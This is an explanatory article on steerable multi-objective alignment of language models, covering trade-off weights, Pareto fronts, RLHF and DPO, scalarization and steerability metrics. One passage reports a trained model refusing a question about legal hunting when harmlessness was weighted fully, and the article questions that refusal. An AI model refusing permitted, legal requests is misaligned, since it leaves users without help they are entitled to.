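# Language models whose trade-offs between preferences can be adjusted at inference

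## From one average preference to several objectives

In research on multi-objective alignment, a steerable language model is commonly one that lets users adjust the balance between several qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity or humour, at inference, when the model is in use after training. A quality counts as an objective if a person or a second model can score a response on it separately. Ordinary chatbots also respond to requests such as "keep it short", but their developers set the general balance between these qualities during training, and set it the same for all users.

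Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt and receives four answers. The scores below are made up and run from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: "Blot it, then soak it in cold water with detergent." | 4 | 9 |
| B: five short numbered steps | 7 | 7 |
| C: a full guide, with the reason for each step and advice for dried stains | 9 | 2 |
| D: three paragraphs on the chemistry of wine, with one usable tip near the end | 5 | 3 |

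B is both more helpful and shorter than D, so a reader who cares only about these two qualities has no reason to pick D. One option dominates another when it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one, a definition that *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) applies to language models. B therefore dominates D, but none of A, B and C dominates another, because every gain in helpfulness reduces brevity. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of achievable score combinations in which no objective can rise without another falling. Which of them is best depends on whether the reader is at a party with a wet sleeve or doing the laundry the next morning.

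The same definitions apply to whole models as well as single answers. Researchers treat a language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and score it by its average on each objective over many prompts. The front is harder to determine for models than for single answers. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that nobody knows the true front in a real application, because better data or a better training algorithm might push it outwards. A published front therefore shows the best results someone reached with one training procedure.

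In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a stated balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, then asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. The model listed deer, ducks, elk and others when helpfulness had all the priority. It gave a similar list when the priority was split evenly, but added that hunters should check local laws and get a licence. It declined to answer when harmlessness had all the priority. Refusing may not be the most harmless reply to a question about a legal hobby, but another model scores harmlessness, and the trained model learns whatever that model rewards.

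### How preference training normally works

The usual training method has no such setting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons (nine responses yield 36). The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses earned higher numbers.

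The step from comparisons to numbers relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. It makes the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is one and an 88% chance if it is two. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

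A policy that chased this number without restraint would soon produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

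average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The penalty also preserves some variety; without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

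The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the total of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the wine question had only two possible answers, and the reference model gave the full guide 80% and the one-liner 20%. If the reward model scored the one-liner one point higher, the one-liner's probability would rise to only 22% with β = 10, but to 40% with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1.

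So β sets how far the policy moves from the reference model towards what the reward favours. It is a poor way to control brevity, because raising it moves the policy back towards the reference model's behaviour, whether or not that is brief. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a response with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability for every β.

Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, so applying the formula directly takes too much computation. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward as β times the logarithm of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), can therefore train the policy on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of the preferred response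 relative to the rejected one. DPO optimises the same penalised objective as training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, but it needs neither step.

### Why the result is one balance for everybody

Both routes fix the balance between qualities in the reward, whether a separate model or the policy itself represents that reward. Each response gets a single number that combines the contractors' preferences about qualities such as length and caution, and a user cannot separate those preferences afterwards.

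Even within the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues wanted two different balances between preferences, but the model could have only one. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, they had their contractors put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers "really care about". The contractors also agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that nobody can align a system to everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that one could condition on the preferences of particular groups. Four years later, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes the standard pipeline as one reward model fitted to pooled judgments.

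Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. In general, this does not produce a fair average of people's preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Across all five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven times, blue six and green two. A model trained on these comparisons would lean towards red, although three of the five people like blue best.

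Borda count also ignores how much an answer matters to the person who wants it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but the poorer students lose information that their college place may depend on.

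The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, so real reward models only approximate the rule. The tendency still seems real, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as a pull towards the compromise response that no group strongly objects to. The paper also reports the classic complaint that such a rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

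The theorem applies to conflicting objectives as well as conflicting people. HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains one set of comparisons in which annotators judged helpfulness and another in which they judged harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both sets together, its input doesn't show which quality the annotator was judging. The rate at which the finished model trades helpfulness for harmlessness therefore depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contains, and perhaps nobody chose that rate.

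A user also can't tell from the scores whether annotators disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared how reward models score pairs of responses on which annotators agreed and pairs on which they split. The models favored one response about as strongly in both cases, even when the researchers trained them on each annotator's label separately.

### Trade-off weights and the brute-force solution

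In multi-objective alignment, developers train a separate reward model for each objective and express the balance between objectives as trade-off weights, written w. These are non-negative numbers, one for each objective, that sum to one. With two objectives, the possible weights lie on a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With three, they fill a triangle, and each corner puts all the priority on a single objective. The general name for these shapes is a simplex.

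*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for training with preference weights, which multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results (linear scalarization). The model is then trained on this sum, with the same penalty as before. In the wine example, equal weights favour answer B, with a total of 7, while weights of 80% on helpfulness and 20% on brevity favour C, with 7.6.

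The obvious way to serve every user is to repeat the whole training for every set of weights and give each user the nearest match, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 runs, three require 66, and four require 286. Coarser steps would reduce the number of runs, but Rame and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can change the resulting policy a great deal, which is a reason to use a fine grid.

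Low-rank adapters make storage the smaller problem. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original parameters and learns only a correction to them. For a large matrix W₀, the correction is a product BA of two thin matrices, so the adapted layer uses W₀ + BA and training changes only B and A. On GPT-3, this reduced the file for one adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared original, instead of 35 terabytes. Developers can add the correction into W₀ before use, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and *BaLoRA* (2026) presents the same construction as its starting point. After that merging, however, requests that need different adapters are hard to combine in one batch, which makes it harder to serve many balances at once.

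Adapters do not reduce the number of training runs, however. Lee and colleagues measured the brute-force method on two objectives with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the 11 runs took 101.94 hours, about 9.3 hours each, on an A100, a common data-centre processor. At the same rate, 66 runs would take about 612 hours, or 25 days on one processor, not counting the extra reward model that a third objective needs. A small laboratory could manage this for a model of that size, but InstructGPT would need far more computation. Ouyang and colleagues put the reinforcement-learning run for their largest model at 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), against 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Sixty-six such runs would take 3,960, more than the original training, and a new base model or one more objective would mean starting over.

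The problem is older than language models. Lee and colleagues trace it to multi-objective reinforcement learning, citing work by White from 1982 and a practical guide by Hayes and colleagues from 2022. Researchers in that field already distinguished between finding a policy for a preference known in advance and finding a coverage set, a collection with a suitable policy for every preference. Training once per set of weights is the most direct way to build a coverage set, and methods that require less computation are still compared against it. Some of these methods train one specialist per objective and combine them, as in the rewarded soups of Rame and colleagues, which average the specialists' parameters. Others train a single model that takes the weights as part of its input. Both kinds are meant to produce a steerable policy, whose balance between objectives a user can change at inference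 without retraining.

Lee and colleagues add a footnote to distinguish "steering" in this sense from activation steering. While a network processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called its activations. In activation steering, a researcher looks for a direction among these numbers that goes with some trait, such as cheerfulness, and adds a multiple of it while the model is writing. The multiple sets how hard to push on the trait. A trade-off weight of 0.7 on helpfulness instead specifies how much helpfulness should count against the other objectives, and researchers can compare the resulting policy with one trained for exactly that balance.

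## What a set of weights selects

In the wine example, linear scalarization selects the one-line answer when helpfulness has less than 40% of the weight, the five short steps when it has between 40% and about 71%, and the full guide when it has more. Every undominated answer is therefore best under some weights. This does not hold for every set of scores, and researchers disagree about whether it holds for language models.

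### Points that a weighted sum cannot reach

Suppose three policies, A, B and C, have average scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. C beats A on the second objective and B on the first, so neither dominates it. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted totals are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 4 for C. One objective always has at least half the weight, so either A or B totals at least 5, and C is never selected. A user who wants a moderate amount of both qualities therefore cannot get it by adjusting the weights. At equal weights A and B tie, and any change in the weights selects one or the other.

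On a graph with one score on each axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the total means moving the line outwards for as long as it still touches a policy. The line from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies behind it. If C scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie in front of the line and have the highest total for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. *DARC* (2026), which describes a way of choosing among candidate responses, proves that a Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum if it is "supported", meaning that a line moved outwards in this way touches it. The points that some weighted sum selects form the convex coverage set. C is on the Pareto front of these three policies but not in their convex coverage set.

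### Chebyshev scalarization and its smooth version

Chebyshev scalarization starts from an ideal point, which combines the best score on every objective and which usually no policy attains. It multiplies a policy's shortfall on each objective by the weight for that objective, and judges the policy by the largest result:

minimise maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)

Here Jᵢ is the policy's average score on objective i and zᵢ is the ideal score. With (10, 10) as the ideal point and equal weights, C wins:

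| Policy | Scores | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| B | (0, 10) | 5 | 5 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 3 |

Any w between 0.375 and 0.625 still selects C. More generally, *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1983 result that every Pareto-optimal policy minimises this quantity under some weights.

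The method needs an ideal point, however, and the highest score a reward model can give is hard to determine. Zhong and colleagues therefore found Chebyshev less suitable for reinforcement learning than for DPO, whose objective has a maximum of zero. Chebyshev can also rate a policy the same as one that dominates it. A policy scoring (4, 7) has the same largest shortfall as C, six points on the first objective, so its three extra points on the second don't improve its rating.

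Because only the largest shortfall counts, the quantity to minimise changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst one, which makes training by small steps harder. Smooth Chebyshev scalarization, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the maximum with

μ · log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)/μ)

With a small μ this is close to the maximum, and with a large μ it ranks policies almost as the weighted sum does. At equal weights and μ = 1, C gets 3.7 and A gets 5.0, so C still wins. At μ = 10, C gets 9.9 and A gets 9.7, so C loses again. The smoothing also breaks the tie between C and the policy scoring (4, 7), which gets a better score of 3.2 at μ = 1.

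### Results on small benchmarks

Even if a formula can select every point on the front, a learning algorithm may not find them all. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested this for multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game in which a submarine collects treasure. The more valuable treasures are farther away, and the submarine loses a point with every step. In the version tested, the ten best outcomes form a front that curves inwards, so most of them are in C's position.

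They trained an agent separately for each of 11 weightings. The weighted sum found two of the ten outcomes, both extremes, and the Chebyshev formula found three. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps the scores separate and learns many policies at once, found nine. The Chebyshev formula's poor result seems to come from how the agent learned rather than from the geometry. The agent applied the formula to its estimates at every move, and Shah and Jeewa note that this procedure is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy.

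In Four-Room, a game with three kinds of object to collect and an unknown Pareto front, the weighted sum instead found more solutions than Chebyshev. From 64 weightings, the weighted sum found 12 different solutions and Chebyshev found 9, according to the results table (the text gives 14 and 11). By either count, most weightings led to no solution or to one that another weighting had already found. Both experiments used small worlds with a limited set of moves, so they are better evidence about the scalarizations than about language models.

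*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used smooth Chebyshev to train agents on city-planning problems in which they allocate resources according to a stated preference. The agents did worse on fronts with gaps and inward curves than on a smooth, outward-curving one. In one problem, an objective gives no reward until the agent has produced more than five units, and the agent often wasted resources by producing too few. The paper describes smooth Chebyshev as more robust to such fronts than a weighted sum, but its main experiments compare training algorithms, so they do not measure how large that advantage is.

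### Whether language models have unreachable points

Zhong and colleagues proved that for language models, weighted sums recover the entire Pareto front. Their argument relies on the fact that a language model chooses its responses at random, according to their probabilities. If a coin toss before each response decides which of two policies answers, the combined procedure also gives every possible response a probability, so it is itself a policy. Its average scores lie on the straight line between those of the two policies. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. At every point on the front of a convex set, there is a line that touches the set, and the slope of that line gives the weights that select the point.

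The theorem assumes that the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and that training reaches the highest possible total for every set of weights. Zhong and colleagues consider these assumptions "easy to satisfy".

The reasoning from two policies to their mixture is exact for average rewards, because the mixture's average reward is the weighted average of theirs. It still holds with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, because a mixture drifts no further than its two parts do on average. It looks less secure for DPO, although the published proof covers that case too, because DPO's objective depends on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, and a mixture can score worse on it than the average of its parts.

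*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives separate support for the reinforcement-learning case. It describes a policy by how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The penalised problem is convex in these frequencies, even if it is not convex in the policy itself. Each set of weights then has exactly one best policy, and each point on the front has a set of weights that selects it.

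*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a front, and that this matters for language models because a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear and non-convex way. The first claim is correct, but the argument in *SURF* shows that a complicated relation between parameters and scores does not by itself make the set of achievable scores non-convex. The disagreement is about whether a finite network, trained in small steps, comes close enough to the unrestricted policy in the theorem.

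Experiments by Lu and colleagues do not settle this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared three fixed weightings of these objectives with two dynamic methods. One dynamic method multiplies the weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the front. With one training algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, this method raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened the average response from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%.

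Because this method multiplies the whole sum by one factor, the ratio between the objectives never changes. Its gains therefore can't come from aiming at points that the weighted sum excludes, and better training is a likelier explanation. The other method shifts weight between objectives during training, and it beat all three fixed weightings in Lu and colleagues' main comparison. Three weightings are too few to show that no fixed weighting could have done as well. They also report that some objectives are learned sooner than others, so changing the weights during training would have an advantage whatever the shape of the front.

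*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (2026) studies helpfulness and harmlessness and separates the two explanations. It describes an optimization gap, where conflicting training signals fragment the model's behaviour across preferences, and a geometric gap, where the weighted sum misses non-convex regions. Fixing only one gap was not enough in that setting. Zhong and colleagues, who studied the same two objectives, instead report smooth fronts that curve outwards. In their two DPO comparisons, Chebyshev dominated a slightly smaller area of score combinations than the weighted sum did (0.317 against 0.322, and 0.334 against 0.337). Different data and training methods could explain the disagreement.

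If a measured front has a dent, a developer can always fill it by choosing at random between the models on either side, though users may not be happy with that. A dent therefore shows that training has fallen short of what randomised policies can achieve on average. This is evidence against the theorem's assumptions about real models, not against its geometry.

### Average scores and single answers

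In the example, an even mix of A and B averages (5, 5), which dominates C. The theorem still holds when mixtures are available, but only because C is no longer on the front, not because some set of weights now selects it.

Suppose that A, B and C each give answers with the same scores every time. Half of the mixture's answers then score (10, 0) and half score (0, 10), so none scores (5, 5). A user who values the lower of the two scores gets 0 from every answer by the mixture and 4 from every answer by C. In the hunting example from Lee and colleagues, a model that gives a bare list of animals half the time and refuses the other half might have the same average scores as one that always adds advice about licences. But a person who asks the first model sees only one reply, which is either the bare list or the refusal.

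Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguish two ways of judging a policy here. The utility of expected scores averages the scores over many responses first and then applies the user's judgement to the averages. The expected utility of scores applies the judgement to each response and then averages the results. They agree whenever the judgement is a weighted sum, because weighting and averaging give the same result in either order. They can disagree for other judgements, including Chebyshev:

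| How the user judges a policy | C | Even mix of A and B | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower of the two average scores | 4 | 5 | Mix |
| Lower score in each response, averaged | 4 | 0 | C |
| Largest weighted shortfall of the average scores | 3 | 2.5 | Mix |
| Largest weighted shortfall in each response, averaged | 3 | 5 | C |

Zhong and colleagues use both versions of Chebyshev. Their general formula applies it to average scores, while their formula for reinforcement learning applies it to each response and then averages the results. In this example, switching between the two reverses the choice between the mix and C. A company that tracks its overall refusal rate may reasonably care about averages, but somebody who asks one question needs a good answer to it. Judging each response therefore seems better for individual users.

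The penalty for drifting from the reference model can preserve balanced answers even under a weighted sum. With equal weights and β = 1, if the reference model gives the three kinds of answer equal probability, the best policy gives A's and B's answers 42% each and C's 16%. If the reference model instead gives C's answer 80%, the best policy gives it 60%. A steerable model may therefore produce sensible compromises at middle settings because its starting model favoured them, even though the weighted sum ranks them last.

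### What equal weights mean

Weights multiply rewards, so their effect depends on the rewards' units. With equal weights, the five-step wine answer has the highest total on the original scores. If a developer multiplies every brevity score by ten, the one-line answer comes first with 47, against 38.5 for the five steps and 14.5 for the full guide, even though nobody's opinion of the answers has changed. To restore the old balance, the developer would have to put about 91% of the weight on helpfulness and 9% on brevity.

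Adding a constant to a reward does not change which policy is best. Zhong and colleagues prove that this holds even if the added amount differs from prompt to prompt, because it affects all responses to a prompt equally. Differences in scale, however, are a problem in practice. They found that a publicly available reward model's outputs were five times as large as those of their own models, so they multiplied their own by five. Without this correction, equal weights on one reward of each kind would have favored the public model's reward by five to one.

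Under the Bradley-Terry model, the units also depend on how consistently people choose. Suppose annotators judging brevity pick the shorter of two typical answers 88% of the time, but annotators judging helpfulness pick the more helpful one only 73% of the time. The fitted brevity rewards will then differ by two points and the helpfulness rewards by one. Equal weights give brevity twice the influence, perhaps only because length is easier to judge. A developer can rescale every reward to have the same spread over a sample of responses. This at least makes the convention explicit, but the result then depends on the sample.

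### Why evenly spaced weights give uneven results

Even with well-chosen units, moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 may change the model far more than moving it from 0.8 to 0.9. Take a policy that can only give A's answer or B's answer, a reference model that finds both equally likely, and β = 1. The probability of A's answer is then:

| Weight on the first objective | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
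| Probability of A's answer | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Of 11 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, four make the model give A's answer at most 2% of the time, four make it do so at least 98% of the time, and only three produce rates in between. A user who wanted A's answer 25%, 50% or 75% of the time would need a weight of about 0.445, 0.5 or 0.555. A smaller β makes the switch more abrupt.

Jiang, Huang and Chen call the rate at which the scores move as the weight changes the traversal speed. For a single choice between responses, with the drift penalty counted in each score, they derive

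v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

The variance measures how much the difference between the two rewards varies across the policy's responses. It is large when the policy divides its probability between responses that favour different objectives, and close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one kind of response. Adding up the speed from zero to w gives the distance travelled along the front, and dividing that by the front's full length gives the share covered. Choosing the weights at which this share reaches equal steps, such as 20%, 40% and 60%, gives evenly spaced results.

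For a real language model, nobody knows the speed in advance, so *SURF* estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights and trains one policy per weight for a limited number of steps. It then measures the distances between the scores of neighbouring policies, uses them to estimate how much of the front each weight has covered, and picks new weights that divide the front into equal estimated shares. Training continues from the existing policies. *SURF* blends each new estimate with the previous one because scores from partly trained policies are noisy.

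The researchers tested this on Reddit summaries with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, using one reward for summary quality and another for factual faithfulness. Compared with evenly spaced weights on the same training budget, *SURF* reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring policies from 65% of the average gap to 30%. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but this ratio varied widely between batches of 64 prompts. The policies also dominated a slightly larger area of score combinations.

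The convergence proof in *SURF* covers two objectives and weighted sums, though the paper also reports better spacing on two artificial non-convex fronts with Chebyshev scalarization. *SURF* measures distance in reward units, so the spacing again depends on how the rewards are scaled. If one reward's range is ten times the other's, the policies will be evenly spaced almost entirely along that reward, and a user may still notice large jumps in the other quality.

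## How steerability is measured

An evaluation of a steerable model must measure both how good the available trade-offs are and whether the model moves between them as asked. The most common measure, hypervolume, measures only the quality of the trade-offs, so a model can score well even if it barely changes its behavior when the user asks for a different one.

### Four measures on five settings

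The table below gives made-up average scores, from 0 to 10, for two policies at five settings. Each pair lists the helpfulness score first and the brevity score second. At each setting, brevity gets the weight not given to helpfulness.

| Weight on helpfulness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide policy | (2, 9) | (4, 8) | (6, 6) | (5, 5) | (9, 2) |
| Narrow policy | (7.8, 8.2) | (7.9, 8.1) | (8, 8) | (8.1, 7.9) | (8.2, 7.8) |

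Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with three objectives) of score combinations that at least one setting matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. If the reference point is (0, 0), each setting covers a rectangle from that point to its own scores, and overlaps count once. For the wide policy, the covered area is 9 high until helpfulness reaches 2, then 8 high until 4, 6 high until 6 and 2 high until 9. The total is 2×9 + 2×8 + 2×6 + 3×2 = 52. The setting that scores (5, 5) adds nothing because it lies inside the rectangle for (6, 6). The same calculation gives the narrow policy a hypervolume of 67.1.

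*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) reports three measures besides hypervolume. The first is the number of undominated settings, meaning those that no other setting of the same policy dominates. The second is each objective's span, the difference between its highest and lowest average scores across the settings. The third is the number of reversals, which are cases where raising an objective's weight from one setting to the next lowers its average score. The wide policy has one reversal, because raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the average helpfulness score from 6 to 5.

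| Measure | Wide policy | Narrow policy | Wide policy, settings in reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervolume | 52 | 67.1 | 52 |
| Undominated settings | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Span (helpfulness, brevity) | 7, 7 | 0.4, 0.4 | 7, 7 |
| Reversals (helpfulness, brevity) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

The narrow policy does best on every measure except span, yet a user who moved the weight from one end to the other would hardly notice a difference. In the last column, the wide policy does roughly the opposite of what its user asks. This changes its reversals but not its hypervolume, undominated settings or span, which don't depend on which weights produced which scores.

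The narrow policy has the higher weighted total for anyone who puts between about 12% and 88% of the weight on helpfulness. But someone who needs the shortest possible answer can get a brevity score of 9 from the wide policy and only 8.2 from the narrow one.

Real models show the same pattern. Karouzos and Aletras trained a control version of their model with both weights fixed at one half. It reached 94% of the full method's hypervolume, but its helpfulness span was only 0.12, compared with 1.93 for the full method.

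### The choice of reference point

Hypervolume is strictly Pareto-compliant, so if one set of policies dominates another, it always has the higher hypervolume. Researchers value this property, which *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) finds in no other common measure. When neither set dominates, which one has the higher hypervolume can depend on the reference point. Moving the reference point in the example to (−10, −10) gives the wide policy the higher hypervolume, 332 to 331.1, because a distant reference point increases the contribution of extreme scores. *Dominance Move* (2017) has a similar case, in which one set of solutions is ahead of another by 44 to 40 with one reference point and behind by 48 to 49 with a different one.

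According to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), a common remedy is to place the reference point slightly below the worst score on each objective among the undominated solutions. In the example, a margin of a tenth of the range puts the reference point at (1.3, 1.3), and the narrow policy leads again.

The choice of reference point for hypervolume is especially arbitrary with reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Karouzos and Aletras rescale the rewards, which puts the reference point at −9 on both. Their equal-weight setting, with scores of 5.6 and 8.5, alone covers 90% of the method's hypervolume. When the reference point is this far from the scores, hypervolume mostly reflects how good the policy is at any setting, and the range of settings adds little.

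Span and reversals can also mislead. A policy can widen its span by getting worse at one end. One baseline in the same paper did this on mathematics problems, where its extra range came from lower accuracy. Karouzos and Aletras count any fall larger than a millionth of a point as a reversal, so a reversal may be noise. A reader needs the scores themselves, or at least hypervolume, span and reversals together.

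### What a model can produce and what users can get from it

A wide span is useful only if people can reach the result they want. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

best possible result − result obtained = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result obtained)

The first bracket is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. A model that could write only one sentence would have no steerability gap, but its producibility gap would be large for nearly everyone.

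To measure the steerability gap alone, researchers sampled an output from a model and asked people to make the same model reproduce it, so the model was certainly able to produce the target. In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images from ten image generators, with five attempts at each. Other people rated 60% of the results unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

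Some of that improvement came from having several tries. The researchers asked a language model to reword each person's first prompt without seeing the target. With the same number of attempts, the best image from its prompts showed 52% of the improvement that people achieved.

In a smaller study of five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 62 people tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline to match a given target. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time. Participants could not use the target headline's words in their prompts, which kept them from dictating the answer but also made the task harder than ordinary use. Developers have also replaced these models since, so the 17% is a poor estimate of how often users get what they want today.

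The gap also depends on the controls a model offers. In another study with 500 people and a single image generator, Vafa and colleagues let some participants choose between suggested variations of an image instead of rewriting their prompt. When the researchers had trained the system to make useful suggestions, the average improvement was more than twice that from rewriting prompts.

### Steering error, miscalibration and side effects

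Trade-off weights express a priority, but a person who wants a text rewritten often has an amount of change in mind, such as slightly longer or much easier to read. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, therefore measure attributes directly and place each text in a "goal-space", with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each attribute. Write z₀ for the source text, z* for the requested result and ẑ for the model's output. Their three measures are

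steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = ‖part of (z* − ẑ) along the requested change‖ / ‖z* − z₀‖

side effects = ‖part of (z* − ẑ) at right angles to the requested change‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

The double bars mean straight-line length, and the requested change runs from z₀ to z*. Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots, as a fraction of the requested change. Side effects, which the paper calls orthogonality, are the movement at right angles to the requested change, as a fraction of the distance the model actually moved.

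Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, so z₀ = (0.3, 0.4). The user wants it harder but no more formal, at z* = (0.7, 0.4), and the model returns a text at ẑ = (0.6, 0.8). The steering error is the length of z* − ẑ = (0.1, −0.4), which is √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41. The model fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. It moved the text by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5, and the 0.4 rise in formality was unrequested, so side effects are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

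The name "side effects" can be misleading when a request involves several attributes. The score is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so it also rises when a model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportions. For example, if a user asks for 0.3 more difficulty and 0.3 more formality but gets only the difficulty, the score is 0.71, even though the model changed nothing the user wanted to keep.

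### The rewriting experiment

Chang and colleagues tested language models on reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length in words. They measured reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence length and syllables per word. Their formality formula counts nouns and adjectives as formal, and pronouns and adverbs as informal. Lexical diversity reflects how quickly a text repeats its words. They chose fixed formulas because a learned grader's mistakes could be mistaken for those of the model under test. They scaled each attribute so that 0 and 1 mark the ends of the middle 95% of 8,303 texts. For reading difficulty, this range runs from about third grade to the end of high school in the United States.

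The test used 64 source texts from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and television recaps. Each text was paired with 32 goals, for 2,048 requests in total. Every goal changed three attributes and left the fourth alone. A template turned each goal's numbers into words, with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the prompt included an instruction not to change anything else. The researchers grouped the results into the same size classes before scoring them, so that the vagueness of words like "slightly" would not count against the model.

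The median steering error of Llama-3.3-70B was 0.452. Choosing attribute levels at random gave 0.770, so the model was clearly following the requests, but not closely. Larger models were better at judging the amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Side effects improved much less. Their median was still 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested change and the actual one. Since every request involved three attributes, some of that angle comes from uneven changes to attributes that the user did want changed.

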